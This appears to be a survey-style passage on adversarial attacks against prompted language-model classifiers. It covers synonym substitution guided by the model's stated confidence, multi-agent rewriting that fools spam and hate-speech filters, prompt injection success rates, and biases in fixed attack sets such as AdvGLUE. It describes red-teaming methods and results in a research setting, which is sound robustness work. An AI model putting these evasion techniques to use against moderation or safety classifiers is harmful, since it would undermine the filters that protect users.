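The large classifiers in the last two sections learned their task from labelled examples, whereas a prompted classifier gets only an instruction, such as a request to sort a news item into one of four topics, followed by the text. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still 75% accurate on AG News under a word-substitution attack when prompted this way. BERT did much worse under TextFooler, even when trained with FreeLB++, but TextFooler had access to BERT's probabilities, while the attack on GPT-4o had only estimates of its probabilities.

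### What an instruction changes

A prompted classifier has not been trained on the task, so it is often less accurate than a fine-tuned one even before an attack. In the tests described below, Llama-3-8B labelled 61.6% of AG News items correctly, compared with about 94% for a fine-tuned BERT.

The attacker usually has less information too. Many commercial services return only the generated text, so TextFooler has no label probabilities to use in choosing substitutions. An attacker who runs an open model can still compute the probability of each label.

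Accuracy also depends on how the developer words the instruction. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if two questions meant the same thing. A more detailed task description lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered pairs from 85.4% to 61.1%, a larger drop than many attacks cause. Telling the models to ignore typos and replaced synonyms left GPT-4's average accuracy across six sets of attacked texts at 78% and lowered GPT-3.5's from 67.4% to 64.1%.

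A prompted model can also give an answer that isn't one of the labels. With the warning in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did this for 2.6% of unaltered texts and 9.8% of attacked ones, often responding that the sentence was jumbled or unclear. GPT-4 tended to answer "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. If researchers count such answers as errors, an attack can be counted as successful even when the model has correctly identified the text as odd.

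### Attacks on the text and on the instruction

A prompt can contain a task description, some worked examples and the text to classify. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) treats adversarial changes to these three parts separately, which matters because different people control them. Someone who posts a message can change its words but not the moderation system's instruction. Altering the instruction therefore tests how carefully the developer has to word it, and has little to do with synonyms in the text.

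In some experiments, the attack can edit both the instruction and the input text. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) did this with exam questions. One of the resulting changes replaced "Answer:" with "note" and left the question itself unchanged.

An attacker can also put a command inside the text (prompt injection). Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found in *From Insight to Exploit* that one such attack succeeded on 38 to 100% of texts against Llama-3-70B, depending on the dataset, but on at most 5.8% against GPT-4o. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. There is no particular reason to expect this training to protect against synonym substitution, since a synonym doesn't conflict with any instruction.

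### Using the model's stated confidence

In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) replace the missing probabilities with a rough estimate, which they compute by asking the model for several guesses at the label and a verbal rating of its confidence in each. Their attack then works much like TextFooler, trying counter-fitted neighbours of a word and keeping a replacement if the estimated probability of the correct label falls. In the main tests, it could change up to five randomly chosen words per text, and the altered text had to keep a similarity score of at least 0.84.

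In one example, the attack altered a sentence that praised a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Llama-3-8B's estimated probability of "negative" rose from 13% to 33% when "refreshingly" was replaced with "blithely", and to 78% when "look" was also replaced with "heed". The model's answer was then wrong according to the original label, although "a blithely serious heed at young women" is not clearly praise.

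Formento and colleagues compared this attack with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which use only the predicted label. Both start from a heavily altered text, as the label-only attack by Maheshwary and colleagues does. The tests used 500 texts each from SST-2, AG News and StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and dataset | No attack | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence-guided |
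|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 61.6 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 60.2 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 32.7 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 87.9 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 66.0 | 48.7 | 52.5 | 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 59.9 | 44.3 | 41.1 | 36.2 |

The confidence-guided attack was the strongest in every row, leaving accuracy 2 to 10 points lower than the better of the two label-only attacks did. Its success rate ranged from 18% for Mistral on SST-2 to 46% for Llama on StrategyQA. A fourth attack, which asked the model to replace words with synonyms, succeeded on less than 4% of texts.

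Some of the confidence-guided attack's lead may come from making more queries before it stops. Against Llama on SST-2, SSPAttack averaged 83 queries per successful attack but only 11 per text overall. Since it succeeded on about one text in ten, it must have stopped after roughly three queries on the others. The confidence-guided attack averaged 22 queries per text.

It is also unclear how well the stated confidence guides the attack. On SST-2, Llama's confidence separated the two labels with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On StrategyQA the score was only 0.66, yet the attack had its highest success rate there. Llama answered only 60% of those yes/no questions correctly, so many of its correct answers were probably close to guesses and easy to overturn.

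The attack's success rate again depends heavily on the limits placed on it. In smaller tests on Llama, allowing 50 synonyms per word instead of one raised the rate from 8% to 33% on SST-2 and from 10% to 31% on AG News. Allowing 20 changed words instead of one raised it from 9% to 34% on AG News. A less restricted attacker could therefore succeed more often than the main results suggest.

Randomness in the model's answers also affects how often attacks succeed. Formento and colleagues ran their main tests with almost no randomness, but language models often sample their answers. With a common sampling setting, the attack's success rate against Mistral on AG News rose from 38% to 78%. Part of that increase may be luck, because an attacker who submits dozens of versions of a text needs only one wrong answer.

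The attacker must also be able to ask the model for a confidence rating, which someone posting to a moderated website usually can't do. Formento and colleagues measured the attack's success using the same prompts as the attack itself, with up to 20 guesses per text. A model prompted for a single label might misclassify only some of the altered texts.

### GPT-4o against smaller models and BERT

Formento and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4o with up to 20 synonyms per word. They also tested Llama-3-8B with 20 synonyms, so the two models can be compared fairly closely. A stronger version of the attack on GPT-4o ranked the words by importance and allowed 50 synonyms per word. It could change up to 5 words on StrategyQA, 10 on SST-2 and 20 on AG News. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack on about 100 texts, with the attack success rate in brackets.

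| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86 → 64 (26%) | 96 → 82 (15%) | 95 → 68 (28%) |
| AG News | 69 → 52 (25%) | 87 → 79 (9%) | 88 → 75 (15%) |
| StrategyQA | 65 → 26 (60%) | 64 → 45 (30%) | 68 → 43 (37%) |

GPT-4o was more robust than Llama-3-8B under the same attack. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy on StrategyQA, so higher clean accuracy can't explain GPT-4o's 19-point lead under attack. Formento and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's larger scale. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and the two models also differ in data and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

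Comparing GPT-4o with BERT is harder. On AG News, the stronger attack had limits similar to those in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, but it could change more words. GPT-4o kept 85% of its correct answers under this attack. Under TextFooler, plain BERT kept 20% and BERT with FreeLB++ kept 54%.

Much of this gap could be due to attackers not seeing the model's probabilities, since BERT with SAFER also looked far more robust in that benchmark when its scores were hidden. The confidence a model states gives an attacker some of this information, but only in coarse steps.

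However, hiding BERT's probabilities does not protect it from an attacker with enough queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RL-ATTACK* that SSPAttack left a BERT classifier with 1.3% accuracy on SNLI after 1,000 queries per text. SSPAttack changed only 1.1% of GPT-4o's correct answers on AG News. The tasks and limits differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4o is more robust than BERT. Running the attack on both models with the same texts and thousands of queries would show how much more robust it is.

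Chen and colleagues attack BERT as a classifier but test Llama 2 and two GPT models on whether they refuse harmful requests, so their results don't compare these models as classifiers. Their attack also allows replacements that are not synonyms, such as changing a full stop to the letter "g".

Any such comparison would also need several attacks, because which model appears more robust can depend on the label-only attack used, as it did with DistilBERT and Qwen2.5.

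### Attacks written by cooperating language models

GPT-4o did much worse when the attacker could rewrite whole texts. Sultana and colleagues split the rewriting among several language models. One explains why the classifier gave its answer, another turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, a third writes the new version, and a fourth scores how similar it is to the original. If the rewrite doesn't fool the classifier or is too different from the original, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds.

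They compared this with PromptAttack, which has a language model alter the text by fixed methods such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases, without feedback on why an attempt failed. The table gives attack success rates in percent on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, guided rewriting | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, guided rewriting | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack |
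|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech | 96.8 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 1.1 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| False statements | 65.5 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Guided rewriting fooled each model on about half of the texts or more, at a cost of about seven cents per text against GPT-4o. PromptAttack rarely fooled either model, so testing with it alone would have overstated their robustness.

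Many of these rewrites may not be valid attacks, though. Sultana and colleagues read them and found that the altered hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals. Spam messages had often lost their links and phone numbers, and some false statements now included fictional scenarios. A language model had still rated these texts as similar to the originals.

The transfer results fit this explanation. Sultana and colleagues tested the successful rewrites on classifiers not used in the attack, and every hate-speech rewrite fooled the new classifier too. They interpret this as strong transfer between models. But any good classifier should give a new label to a message that is no longer hateful, so we'd also expect perfect transfer if the rewriting had changed the correct answer.

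An attacker who can only substitute words from fixed synonym lists has much less freedom, and the results on GPT-4o reflect this. Sultana and colleagues' high success rates therefore don't show how often a synonym attack would work.

### Why fixed sets of attacked texts favour newer models

Attacking a large model takes many queries, so researchers often reuse texts that others altered to fool an older model. This can make the large model look far more robust than the older one even when it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack run directly on either of two classifiers fools it on 60% of texts, but that texts that fool the first classifier fool the second only 30% of the time. On a test set of texts that fooled the first, the first scores 0% and the second 70%, although the two are equally robust to the attack.

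Dubrovsky and colleagues attacked three open models on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They used the BAE attack, guided by the probabilities of the four answers. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on the original questions and on the versions altered to fool it.

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69 | 74 |
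| Altered to fool Mistral | 47 | 64 | 68 |
| Altered to fool Llama | 53 | 53 | 69 |
| Altered to fool Qwen | 51 | 60 | 52 |

Each model lost 12 to 22 points on the questions altered to fool it, but only 5 to 9 points on those altered to fool the other models. Qwen scored highest on the questions altered to fool Llama, but 8 points below Llama on those altered to fool Qwen. On the questions altered to fool each model, the three scored within 6 points of each other, at 47%, 53% and 52%.

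Dubrovsky and colleagues then made the attack selective by accepting only changes that left the other two models' answers correct. Mistral's accuracy fell by 13 points, while Qwen's stayed the same and Llama's rose by 2. A dishonest benchmark designer could use such edits to lower one competitor's score while hardly affecting the others.

They also compared sizes within a family and suggest that larger models may be more sensitive. But in each comparison they attacked the largest model and tested the smaller ones on the same altered questions, which favours the smaller ones for the reason above. When they attacked the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 directly, it lost 17 points, the same as the 11-billion-parameter version.

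### AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++

AdvGLUE, the best-known fixed set, has the same weakness. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built it by attacking three classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) on five language-understanding tasks. They kept an automatically altered text only if it fooled all three. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. At least four out of five human annotators then had to agree on the original label. The filters removed about 90% of the altered texts.

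The human check makes AdvGLUE's labels far more reliable than those of most attacks. But requiring every text to fool BERT and RoBERTa puts these two networks at a disadvantage. Newly fine-tuned copies of BERT-large averaged 33.7% on AdvGLUE, compared with 85.8% on the original tasks, and those of RoBERTa-large averaged 50.2%, compared with 91.4%. DeBERTa-large, which was not a target, scored 60.9% on AdvGLUE.

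The disadvantage doesn't explain every difference. ELECTRA-large was not a target either, but it scored only 41.7%, less than RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the texts expose weaknesses many models share.

AdvGLUE also covers much more than word substitution. Of its 4,978 test texts, 1,251 come from attacks that only replace words with related ones. The others contain misspellings, paraphrases, distracting additions or a mixture of several methods, or are difficult examples that people wrote by hand.

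In 2023, *DecodingTrust* reported average accuracies on AdvGLUE of 67.4% for GPT-3.5 and 78.2% for GPT-4, both prompted without examples. The best model on the public leaderboard scored 65.8%. GPT-4 looked much more robust because its accuracy was 9 points lower than on unaltered texts, while the leaderboard model's was 27 points lower.

*DecodingTrust* then introduced AdvGLUE++, which contains texts produced by word-level attacks on three open chat models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. Like the GPT models, these models generate text, and two of them were trained partly on outputs from OpenAI's models. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Its last two columns show how often the models mislabelled the texts from TextFooler.

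| Texts altered to fool | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-4, accuracy | GPT-3.5, TextFooler errors | GPT-4, TextFooler errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 67.4 | 78.2 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Alpaca | 49.2 | 55.6 | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| Vicuna | 50.4 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 57.2 |
| StableVicuna | 59.7 | 63.3 | 37.1 | 28.9 |

GPT-4's average accuracy was 15 to 23 points lower on the new texts. The same kind of attack also caused more errors when it had targeted a chat model instead of BERT, though the increase was small for StableVicuna.

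Some of this drop probably comes from bad labels. On question pairs altered to fool Alpaca, GPT-4's accuracy was 23% and GPT-3.5's was 25%, whereas GPT-4 scored 92% on the question pairs in AdvGLUE. Guessing between the two answers would give about 50%, so scores this low suggest that many of the altered questions no longer meant what they had before. On film-review sentences, by contrast, GPT-4 did better on all three new sets (77 to 85%) than on AdvGLUE (70%).

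AdvGLUE++ is also a fixed set for GPT-4, since its attacks targeted other models. A fair test has to attack each model separately, with the same limits and budget, as the test on GPT-4o did. The older sets may also overlap with the pretraining data of later models, since Wang and colleagues published part of AdvGLUE in 2021.

### Frontier and reasoning models

No published study appears to have run an adapted word-substitution attack on a frontier model of 2026 used as a classifier, or on a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Formento and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which stronger models have since replaced. Chen and colleagues included GPT-5.4-mini, but only in their test of harmful requests. They left out more advanced models because the providers ban accounts that send such requests. Swapping synonyms into film reviews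 shouldn't lead to a ban.

Reasoning could make a model more or less robust. Working through a sentence step by step may help the model identify "heed" as an odd substitute for "look" and recover the intended meaning. But if the provider shows the written reasoning, it could give an attacker better feedback than a confidence rating would. No one has measured either effect yet.

The effect of adversarial training on prompted classification is just as uncertain. Formento and colleagues propose adding the altered texts to a model's instruction training but did not test this, so their results don't show whether such training would protect a model only on the tasks and prompts it includes or also on a new instruction.
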